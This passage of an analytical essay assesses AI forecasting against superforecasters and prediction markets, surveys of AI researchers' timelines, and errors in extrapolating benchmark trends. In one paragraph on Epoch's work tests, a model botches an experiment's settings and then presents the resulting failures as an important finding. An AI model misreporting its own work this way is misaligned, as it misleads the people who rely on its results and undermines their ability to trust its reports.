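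When hundreds of systems compete, some will rank highly by luck. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, but a month later three of them had fallen below. The main leaderboard reduces this problem by waiting 50 days before it lists a new system. Metaculus has a better solution for its team contest. It chooses the ten bots on one set of questions and compares them with the professionals on another, so luck on the first set does not carry over to the comparison.

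### Comparison with the market price

Market questions raise a different problem because forecasters can see the market price and could score well by copying it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had done almost exactly this. Its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of the 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared the accuracy of 527 ForecastBench entries with that of the market price. Of these, 442 (84%) were significantly less accurate than the market. After correcting for the flukes expected in 527 tests, Dominus found none that was significantly more accurate.

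The institute's own test models, which it ran with and without the price, show how valuable the price is:

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| The institute's models without the market price | 51.5 |
| The institute's models with the market price | 68.1 |
| The market price from the prompt, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

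These models did barely better than answering 50% every time when they weren't shown the price. Seeing the price helped, but they would have done better still by repeating it unchanged as their forecast. They are plain LLMs that can't search for news, though, so we can't infer much from these results about systems like Cassi's.

The figure of 442 also seems slightly too harsh. Dominus describes it as the number of forecasters who did worse than the price they were shown, but the adjusted score uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is about ten days newer. In a separate comparison with the older price, which entrants saw, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75%) did no better than copying it. Most entries fail to beat the price in either comparison, though such counts are better evidence about the typical entry than about the best.

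Two forecasters appeared to beat the market when Dominus tested them separately. Cassi's squared error was 0.022 lower than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that testing these two alone is fair because other people had already singled them out. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited before they had made any of these forecasts, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had ranked first, partly on the same questions. Some of Cassi's lead over the market may therefore be luck.

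Human forecasters also had the market price, and some relied on it. One superforecaster explained a forecast by writing that the market's 36% seemed "about right". Overall, though, the human forecasters improved on the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reports the same contrast in its analysis of 25 ForecastBench rounds. Leading LLMs added almost nothing to the market price and didn't improve over two years, while superforecasters added far more in the one round with human data. The preprint came out in June 2026, just before the institute announced Cassi's result.

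The Financial Times compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI matched the market but didn't beat it, and wrote in its reasoning that it had relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI's estimate had fallen below 90%. Good Judgment takes this as evidence that humans can tell when a market is wrong. But one confident forecast that came true is weak evidence, and the whole test can't have covered many more than a dozen decisions, because the Federal Reserve normally sets rates only eight times a year.

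Whether an AI's reliance on market prices matters to a user depends on the question. Anyone can look up the market forecast for the next rate decision, so an AI that repeats it adds nothing. A ministry that wants to know whether a neighbouring country will close a particular border crossing probably has no market to consult, so it needs to know how accurate an AI is without a market price. ForecastBench's main leaderboard doesn't measure this, because every forecaster on it starts with a price. Metaculus's contests are closer to the ministry's situation, although a bot may still find a market on a related question.

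### The premature claims of 2024

AI researchers had announced superhuman forecasting long before these results. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, published in September 2024, Phan, Zeng and colleagues introduced FiveThirtyNine, a bot that the Center for AI Safety had built on GPT-4o. They wrote that it outperformed experienced human forecasters.

Their evidence came from 177 past questions on Metaculus. The Decoder's *AI system FiveThirtyNine reportedly outperforms human forecasters* gives the bot's accuracy as 87.7% and the Metaculus crowd's as 87.0%, a difference of about one question. The bot's margin of error was 1.4 percentage points, twice its lead, so even taken at face value, the test could show only that the bot was about as accurate as the crowd.

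The bot also made its forecasts after the events had happened. Phan's group asked it about events too recent to be in its training data, and tried to restrict its searches to older articles. This is a quick way to test a system, but information from after the event easily leaks in. A search engine may give the wrong date for an article, or a publisher may have updated an old page. The developers can also be wrong about when the model's training data end, and telling a model to ignore part of its training data doesn't work well.

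The comparison with the crowd was also uneven. According to Metaculus's review, the crowd was more accurate than the bot on the same questions, with a lower Brier score (0.0952 versus 0.0999). The bot scored better, at 0.0934, only after Phan and colleagues applied Platt scaling to its forecasts but not to the crowd's. Another researcher tried the bot on different questions and couldn't reproduce the result.

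The problem went beyond FiveThirtyNine. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, published the same month, criticised four papers for misleading claims that AI matched or beat human forecasters. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and acknowledged a conflict of interest, but Metaculus's live contests supported its scepticism. Professional forecasters clearly beat the best bots in that quarter's contest, and by a wider margin nine months later.

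A more careful claim followed in November 2025, when *AIA Forecaster* (2025) answered "in the affirmative" the question of whether LLMs could match expert forecasters. The system's Brier score was 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters, on two rounds of ForecastBench. These questions had also already resolved, and the developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test, but it had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters. Metaculus's reviewers thought this was the best of the parity claims but not conclusive.

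Live contests have since produced results close to what these announcements claimed, but the announcements were premature. In 2024, replacing professional forecasters with a bot would have made the forecasts noticeably worse.

### What the contests leave out

Most of the evidence covers short-range questions. ForecastBench includes some about events ten years away, but it scores a question only once the answer is known, and so far it has mainly scored short-range ones. Metaculus's questions for professional forecasters usually resolve within a few months. We therefore don't know whether AI would match superforecasters at predicting a country's politics in 2031. Superforecasters don't have much of a record at that range in these contests either.

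Conditional questions are another gap. AI did significantly worse on them in the institute's earlier test, which is now about a year old. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an ordinary intelligent person. They expected a better measurement within months.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not help a voter or a minister judge what effect a choice would have. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins the next election. This might be because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already failing, not because its policies cause recessions. An AI could try to separate the two explanations by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing those that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no factors produce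 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team to forecast but manageable for an AI.

The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test whether AI systems confuse causes with associations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they cannot do with a real election. However, success in a game would be limited evidence about real politics.

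The contests also cover much more than politics and society. ForecastBench takes its dataset questions from five sources. One, ACLED, records political violence and protests, while the others supply information such as economic statistics, share prices and facts from Wikipedia. Metaculus's spring tournament covered elections, geopolitics, law and social science, but also space, sport and cryptocurrencies. Two typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public.

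Metaculus reports its spring results by question format, not by topic, so the bots could have tied with top humans overall while doing worse on political and social questions. If a third of the questions were about politics and society, and the bots trailed by 3 points on those but led by 1.5 points on the rest, the average gap would be zero. Nothing suggests that this happened, but "level with top humans" describes the bots' results across a mix of subjects.

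Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has begun a more direct comparison. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists predictions of political events by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. The group has expert forecasts for six of the events, which will be far too few to rank the forecasters. It would need to repeat the exercise many times before it could say whether AI predicts political events as well as the experts do.

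## How researchers' views have changed

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked when machines will match people at work in general. The answers show only indirectly whether researchers think AI can predict people and society, since someone who expects AI to write all software by 2030 may still doubt that it can predict who will be evicted. But people often cite these surveys as evidence of what experts think, and the forecast dates have sometimes moved by more than a decade within a few years.

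### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 wave. The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, 15% of those contacted. They estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be achieved, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

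Their combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2047. In 2022, a survey of 738 researchers put the date at 2060. In 2016, the date was 2061, based on answers from 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The date moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out during those 14 months and may explain some of the jump, but part of it was probably a change of mood in a year when AI was constantly in the news. The same surveys also asked about 32 specific tasks, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average. For 11 of the tasks, the date moved later. If researchers had learned from GPT-4 which abilities were coming sooner, these answers should have changed more. Most of the tasks already had dates within ten years, which left less room for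 change, but the 13-year jump for high-level machine intelligence was also proportionally larger, at about a third of the remaining wait.

Forecasts have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. AI had not become less capable in those three years, so forecasts can evidently move back 14 years without any setback in the technology. Researchers new to the survey gave 2060 for a slightly easier milestone, which covered almost all economically relevant tasks.

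AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in late 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The 475 respondents to a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, sounded more sceptical. Among them, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. 79% disagreed that perceptions of AI's capabilities match reality. These answers are compatible with those from AI Impacts, because someone can expect human-level AI in the 2040s from methods that nobody has invented yet. The answers about scaling are also hard to check, because developers have combined larger models with new training methods and tools. Even if AGI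 arrived next year, people could argue about whether scaling had produced it.

### Why the dates are weak evidence

The answers in the 2023 survey depended heavily on how AI Impacts put the question:

| What respondents had to estimate | Even chance by |
|---|---|
| The year when the probability for all tasks reaches 50% | 2040 |
| The probability for all tasks after 10, 20 and 50 years | 2057 |
| Both versions combined (the published figure) | 2047 |
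| When machines could fully take over every occupation | 2116 |

Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably take over every occupation too, yet respondents put these two milestones about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They first asked the people in the last row about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think more about the obstacles.

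The wording matters less for comparisons over time, because AI Impacts used the same questions in each wave. Even 2057, the later of the two dates for all tasks, is earlier than the combined date from 2022, so researchers did come to expect human-level AI sooner. The surveys are much better evidence of this change than of when human-level AI will arrive.

Turning thousands of answers into one date also requires choices that don't appear in the headline. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three researchers are certain that the date will be 2035, 2045 and 2100. The average of their dates is 2060. If we average their probabilities for each year instead, the combined probability passes 50% in 2045. The choice of curve matters most for distant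 dates. If someone gives a 30% chance within 50 years and no estimate beyond that, the shape of the curve determines the year in which they reach 50%.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 results, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the mix of respondents, but the views of the other 85% remain unknown. Background seems to matter, since researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. A more self-selected group can give very different answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which most respondents were either in the first years of an AI career or didn't work in AI, and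 half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

AI researchers have forecast poorly on at least one kind of question that we can now check. In 2023, they estimated that AI would have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median answer in the late 2024 survey wave was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who writes about AI and took part in some of the forecasting, had given AI only a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027.

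A forecaster who gives an even chance of a milestone by 2054 also allows some chance of it by 2026, so an early arrival doesn't prove the forecast was bad. But Todd found that AI experts had underestimated progress on most measures of AI's capabilities over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Experts who underestimate AI's abilities in mathematics may therefore still be right about its effects elsewhere.

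Relying on people with good forecasting records instead of AI experts wouldn't clearly make predictions more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts that superforecasters and specialists had made in 2022 about subjects including AI, climate and nuclear war, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

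AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods has a fair reply to some of this. It notes that four differently worded questions about the risk of human extinction all produced medians of 5% or 10%, so wording doesn't always change the answer. But agreement between wordings can't show that an estimate is right. Grace and colleagues write that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, and they recommend using the answers alongside other evidence.

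### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Since June 2025, the institute behind ForecastBench has been surveying a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, along with members of the public. It repeats some questions to compare the same people's answers over time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panellists' answers from mid-2025 with their answers from April and May 2026. Panellists rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. Individually, 74% stayed within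 one point of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more and 11% went down by more. This is a small shift after nine months of rapid progress in AI.

In the same round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition requires a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' median year is 2050. Their overall probability passes 50% later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065, because it includes the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree. An overall 50% corresponds to 62.5% if the panel does agree.

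In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave 2047 for a harder milestone that also included physical work. The panel is a different group, and it was forecasting when a majority would agree that AGI exists, which could take years longer than building it. Comparing the two forecasts therefore doesn't show that experts have become more pessimistic since 2023.

Such indirect questions are easy to misreport. The institute asked what share of panellists would later choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally described the answer, 23%, as the probability that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

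Other questions had answers within weeks. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before an AI fails more than 20% of the time. When the spring round opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Panellists who raise their forecasts after a result like this are responding to a measurement, but the reason for a move from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale of historical importance is harder to identify.

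In a round published in February 2026, the panel also forecast when an AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Five months later, the institute announced that several systems had probably matched that score. Matching the score falls short of beating it, but the superforecasters' forecast now looks the closest of the three.

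The panellists didn't necessarily think the result would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes some who made some of the company's objections to ForecastBench before anyone knew the result. One superforecaster thought that for AI, "the last bit of improvement is going to be brutally hard," but Cassi's system seems to have made that improvement within months.

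### Changes of mind about forecasting events

In *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (Conversations with Tyler, July 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen and the election forecaster Nate Silver returned to their 2024 disagreement about when AI would match superforecasters. Silver had said it would take at least 10 to 15 years, and he still thought this was about right. Cowen had said two to three years, so a year later he said one to two.

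Silver, who consults for the prediction market Polymarket, argued that forecasting is unlike the mathematics competitions in which AI had just reached gold-medal standard, because the world changes while you are trying to predict it. LLMs were also very bad at poker, where players have to adapt to one another. He suspected that AI companies were partly teaching to the test. Cowen replied that superforecasters are "not that impressive". He thought they were disciplined people with good methods, which an AI could copy. He guessed that a five-page prompt written by five superforecasters would be enough for GPT-5, which was about to come out.

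When Bastani and colleagues compared the two forecasts in October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead. The announcement of probable parity came in July 2026, one year after the conversation and at the early end of Cowen's range. Silver's estimate of 10 to 15 years was far too long for the kind of question that forecasting contests ask. Cowen was right about the date but probably too optimistic about how easy it would be, since the systems that caught up do much more than follow a good prompt. Silver also said that the answer depends on how competitive the exercise is. That claim has held up better, since few AI systems have beaten prediction markets, where other traders have already used most of the available information.

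On 31 July 2025, about a week after that conversation, Robert de Neufville published "Language Models Still Can't Forecast". His claim that LLMs couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions agreed with the measurements of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 questions from Metaculus. Their Brier scores appeared better than those of the site's ordinary users but were significantly worse than those of a group of superforecasters.

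De Neufville had thought LLMs might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed unable to produce new insights at the edge of human knowledge. By August 2026 they were solving important open problems in mathematics, so he concluded that this explanation was wrong. He also pointed to the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest in which AI systems held five of the top ten places at the time, including first.

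He has also changed his mind about what forecasting requires. He used to think that poorer judgement would hold AI back, since it lacks the sense people get from experience of how things usually go. He now suspects that human forecasters often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. An LLM can do a week of his research in half an hour, so it can look up how often something has happened before instead of relying on a hunch. He still sees faults in AI forecasters, such as overconfidence and missed connections, but notes that people have them too.

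The contest results are the strongest of these reasons. AI's success at mathematical problems removes an objection but doesn't show that a model can forecast an election, and the argument about judgement is a plausible interpretation that nobody has tested separately. De Neufville's declared work for Preseen gives him a stake in the new view, but anyone can check the contest results, and they would justify a similar change of mind in someone without a stake.

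Some early claims by people who sell AI forecasts have proved right. In November 2025, Toby Shevlane of Mantic told de Neufville that within a few months, systems like Mantic's would no longer be clearly worse than human professionals. Metaculus's spring 2026 contest supported this prediction for the bots as a team but less so for single systems, because most of the professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

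The Forecasting Research Institute has changed what it does as well as what it reports. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard in September on which a group of LLMs estimates the probability of disasters caused by AI. Less than a year earlier, the institute's benchmark had shown superforecasters clearly ahead of LLMs. The dashboard relies too heavily on the new results, because the contests have mostly scored short-range questions about much more ordinary events.

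### Doubts about predicting individuals

Researchers have not similarly changed their minds about predicting what will happen to particular people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known sceptics. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, they criticise tools that predict individuals' futures to decide who gets a job, bail or a visit from social services. They don't think better algorithms will fix these tools, because so much of a person's future depends on chance and unrecorded facts.

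They also argue that an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. One of their examples is a model trained on hospital records, which learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without asthma. This was true, but only because hospitals had been giving the patients with asthma intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. More computing power doesn't solve this problem, since the model had learned the pattern in its data correctly.

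The measurements published since 2024 give skeptics little reason to change their view. Machine learning still explains little of the variation in most life outcomes, and two years of progress in LLMs barely improved the interview-based digital twins. Some of the more optimistic researchers have become more cautious. The Stanford group no longer suggests that GPT-4 may surpass human forecasters at predicting the results of experiments, and Centaur's developers dropped their boldest description of the model before publication.

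Silver was very doubtful about AI forecasters, but he is much more confident about predicting how individuals vote. He told Cowen that he could probably predict someone's vote with 90% accuracy from their name and zip code, because these reveal a lot about age, ethnicity and income. He offered no test of this figure. Even if the figure is too high, votes are unusually easy to predict, because political views follow group membership more closely than most opinions do. His two positions are consistent, because a one-point error in estimating a party's support hardly affects guesses about individuals but can make the forecast of a close election wrong.

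Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted, in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They believe that skilled forecasters are already close to the limit that chance places on accuracy. The prediction looked safe at the time, because bots were losing to Metaculus's professionals by a wide margin. The teams are now level, which makes the prediction look less safe but doesn't refute it. It would be wrong if the bots began to beat the professionals by several points season after season, particularly on political questions.

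## What trend lines have predicted well and badly

Narayanan and Kapoor based their prediction on an argument about how close skilled forecasters already are to the limits of foresight. The Forecasting Research Institute used a simpler method, measuring how quickly AI scores on ForecastBench had been improving and assuming that the rate would continue.

### A projection that came true

The institute published its calculation in January 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a post by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.117. A year later, a preview version of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102, still 0.017 worse than superforecasters.

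yearly improvement = 0.117 − 0.102 = 0.015

time needed to close the gap = 0.017 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 1.1 years

Counting from October 2025, this gives parity in about November 2026, which was the institute's central projection, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, four months before the central date, the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity. If they had, the gap closed about 50% faster than the trend line implied. But the institute's test couldn't rule out a small human lead, so the true date may be later than July and closer to the projection.

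The institute also projected when AI would reach parity on each type of question. It projected June for dataset questions, and AI reached parity in May. It projected August for market questions, and Dominus dates the first AI lead on those to 29 June.

A 22-month range is a lenient test, but it excluded the 10 to 15 years that Silver expected. The trend line also did better than the institute's own panel, whose median superforecaster predicted 2028, though that forecast was for beating the score, which is slightly harder than matching it.

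Several things made this extrapolation safer than most. The institute projected the same score that it had been measuring, and it extended the line only about as far forward as the two measurements were apart. People had already achieved the target score, so it was clearly achievable. The improvement also came from more than one source. xAI gave Grok each question and its standard search and coding tools, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi built the longer process of searching and combining models described earlier, with an extra step for market questions. If its forecast was far from the market price, an LLM reviewed it and could change it. That step alone improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, which is about eight months of progress at the usual rate. (It also means that some of the progress came from better use of market prices, which is no help to a user whose question has no market.)

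The same line becomes absurd if we extend it further. A score of 0.102 in October 2025, improving by 0.015 a year, would reach zero in the summer of 2032, which would mean that AI knew the outcome of every question in advance. Improvement has to slow before then, but nobody knows when.

Plotting the published scores without checking how the institute calculates them would also have been misleading. On market questions, the superforecasters' Brier Index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024 and their adjusted score had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the formula that converts adjusted scores to the index. The formula uses the average difficulty of all the market questions so far, which newer questions had raised. Extending this line would have suggested that superforecasters were losing 14 points a year and would, by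 the middle of 2028, do worse than someone who always answers 50%.

### Test scores and useful work

A benchmark score can rise quickly while performance on the work it is supposed to represent improves much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

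Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how the research group Epoch AI gave six such models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders judged the work by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average.

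Epoch would have rejected or revised each of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark that supplies the experiment and tests only the analysis wouldn't detect a mistake like this.

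In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models, including newer ones, met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Their ECI scores gave no reason to expect a 17-point difference.

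Eleven tasks at one organisation are a small sample, and models that score 65% may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so they aren't necessarily 65% of the way to replacing anyone. But usefulness can improve more suddenly than scores. An AI that gets most charts nearly right saves little time if someone has to check and repair every chart, but it saves a lot once it usually gets them right at the first attempt. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and now partly automates that work.

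### Progress on a different target

Another mistake is to assume that one kind of prediction is improving as fast as another. Between 2024 and 2026, AI forecasters went from clearly behind superforecasters to roughly level with them, while interview-based digital twins gained less than one percentage point. Because both count as "predicting people and society", a company selling digital twins could easily cite the forecasting trend as evidence for its own product.

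Even closely related abilities can improve at different rates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration in one of four measures of AI capability, which was based on the coding test WeirdML V2. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. One explanation Epoch suggests is that developers haven't aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164 and set a record in mathematics, but trailed Fable 164 to 167 in software engineering.

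The best-known failure of this kind concerns radiology, not social prediction. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed for ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists.

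Hinton was right that software would get much better at reading scans. His forecast failed because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes deciding which scan a patient needs, carrying out procedures and discussing results with other doctors. He has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

The advice about training also assumed that better software would reduce the need for radiologists. Suppose radiologists spend 40% of their time reading scans and AI halves that. Each patient then takes 20% less of their time. If doctors respond to cheaper, faster scans by sending 25% more patients for them, hospitals need exactly as many radiologists as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). A young doctor who took Hinton's advice needed a forecast of employment, which error rates on X-rays couldn't provide.

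Claims about simulated people also often rely too heavily on success at one task. An LLM that ranks messages as well as experts do can do one part of a social scientist's work, but that is little evidence that it can replace the human participants in a study.

### Scores near a ceiling

A score with a maximum can't rise in a straight line forever, and the shape of its curve can mislead long before it reaches that maximum. Suppose an AI's odds of solving a typical problem double every year, starting from a 1% success rate.

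| Year | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 11 | 95% |
| 12 | 98% |

The AI's odds double every year. In year 3, someone who has seen the rate nearly double each year might expect about 60% by year 6, but it reaches only 39%. In year 12, someone else sees a gain of only two or three points and wrongly concludes that progress has stalled.

OpenAI has scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so the next model's score there will be nearly the same however much the model has improved. The strategy video game Slay the Spire may soon have the same problem. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Their win rate now has less than 10 points left to rise unless the testers make the game harder.

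The highest achievable accuracy in predictions about people is often well below 100%. Park's twins that used interviews and survey answers matched 73% of people's answers. When people answered again two weeks later, they matched only about 80% of their own earlier answers, so the twins have roughly 7 points left to gain. An investor who extends the trend line from 73% towards 100% is paying for improvement that may be impossible. Nobody knows the limit for event forecasts, because nobody knows how much of politics is predictable.

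### The best of many entries

Leaderboards report the best score, which tends to rise as more systems compete, even if none of them gets better. Suppose every system on a leaderboard has a true score of 70, but luck typically moves its result up or down by 2 points. The best score will average about 73 with 10 systems, 75 with 100, and 76 with 500. If these were the numbers of entrants in three successive years, a graph of the winning scores would rise each year even though the systems had not improved.

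ForecastBench had tested 527 entries by August 2026, and Dominus worked out how many of them would appear to beat the market price by luck. Before any correction for the number of tests, 437 were clearly less accurate than the market. The other 90 might have been about as good. If none of the 90 had any real advantage, chance alone would make about two look significantly better than the market, and only Cassi's system and the median superforecaster did. Dominus had reasons to test these two separately, but Cassi's lead over the market is still a poor starting point for a trend.

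This problem probably doesn't explain all of the AI gains on ForecastBench. Metaculus's team contest largely avoids it, and bots caught up with the professionals there too in 2026. Following systems built the same way each year gives a more reliable trend, as does retesting each winner on new questions and plotting the second score.

### Expecting too little

Most of the errors so far have been overestimates, but extending the trend in Metaculus's results in mid-2025 would have greatly underestimated the bots. Over four quarters, the bot team's average scores against the professionals were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. A straight line through these results falls by 3.5 points a quarter and reaches about −30 in early 2026. The bots actually scored −1.25 that spring.

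*AI forecasting in 2026* gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way for each of the four results. All four were therefore compatible with a constant gap of 15 points, so there was little evidence of a trend to extend. It was fair to say that the bots showed no sign of catching up, but not that they were falling further behind.

A more careful projection, published on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, extended the trend for ordinary LLMs on Metaculus, then added nine months of progress for the elaborate programs that developers build around them. This gave the best AI systems about 31 points, against 36 for top professionals. In Metaculus's spring results, published two months later, the bot and professional teams were nearly level, but nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. So the projection was about right for single systems but would have been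 misleading about teams.

People have also underestimated AI progress because they thought it was slowing down. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines from late 2024 declaring scaling dead. According to those reports, AI companies were no longer gaining enough from using more computing power in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. The disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm this.

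In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models on company code that it had kept out of training. Loss is the same kind of score that Binz's group used for Centaur, and here it measures how well a model predicts each next piece of text (lower is better). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The headlines were therefore partly right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI.

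Treating pretraining as the whole of AI progress was a mistake. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Models could therefore become much more capable while loss stayed flat.

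The flat line didn't last either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Until February 2026 the loss fell by 0.022 a year, and after that by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the probability the models gave each correct piece of text had been rising by about 2% a year, and then began rising at a rate of 17% a year. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the measurements as confirmation that the supposed plateau was not real.

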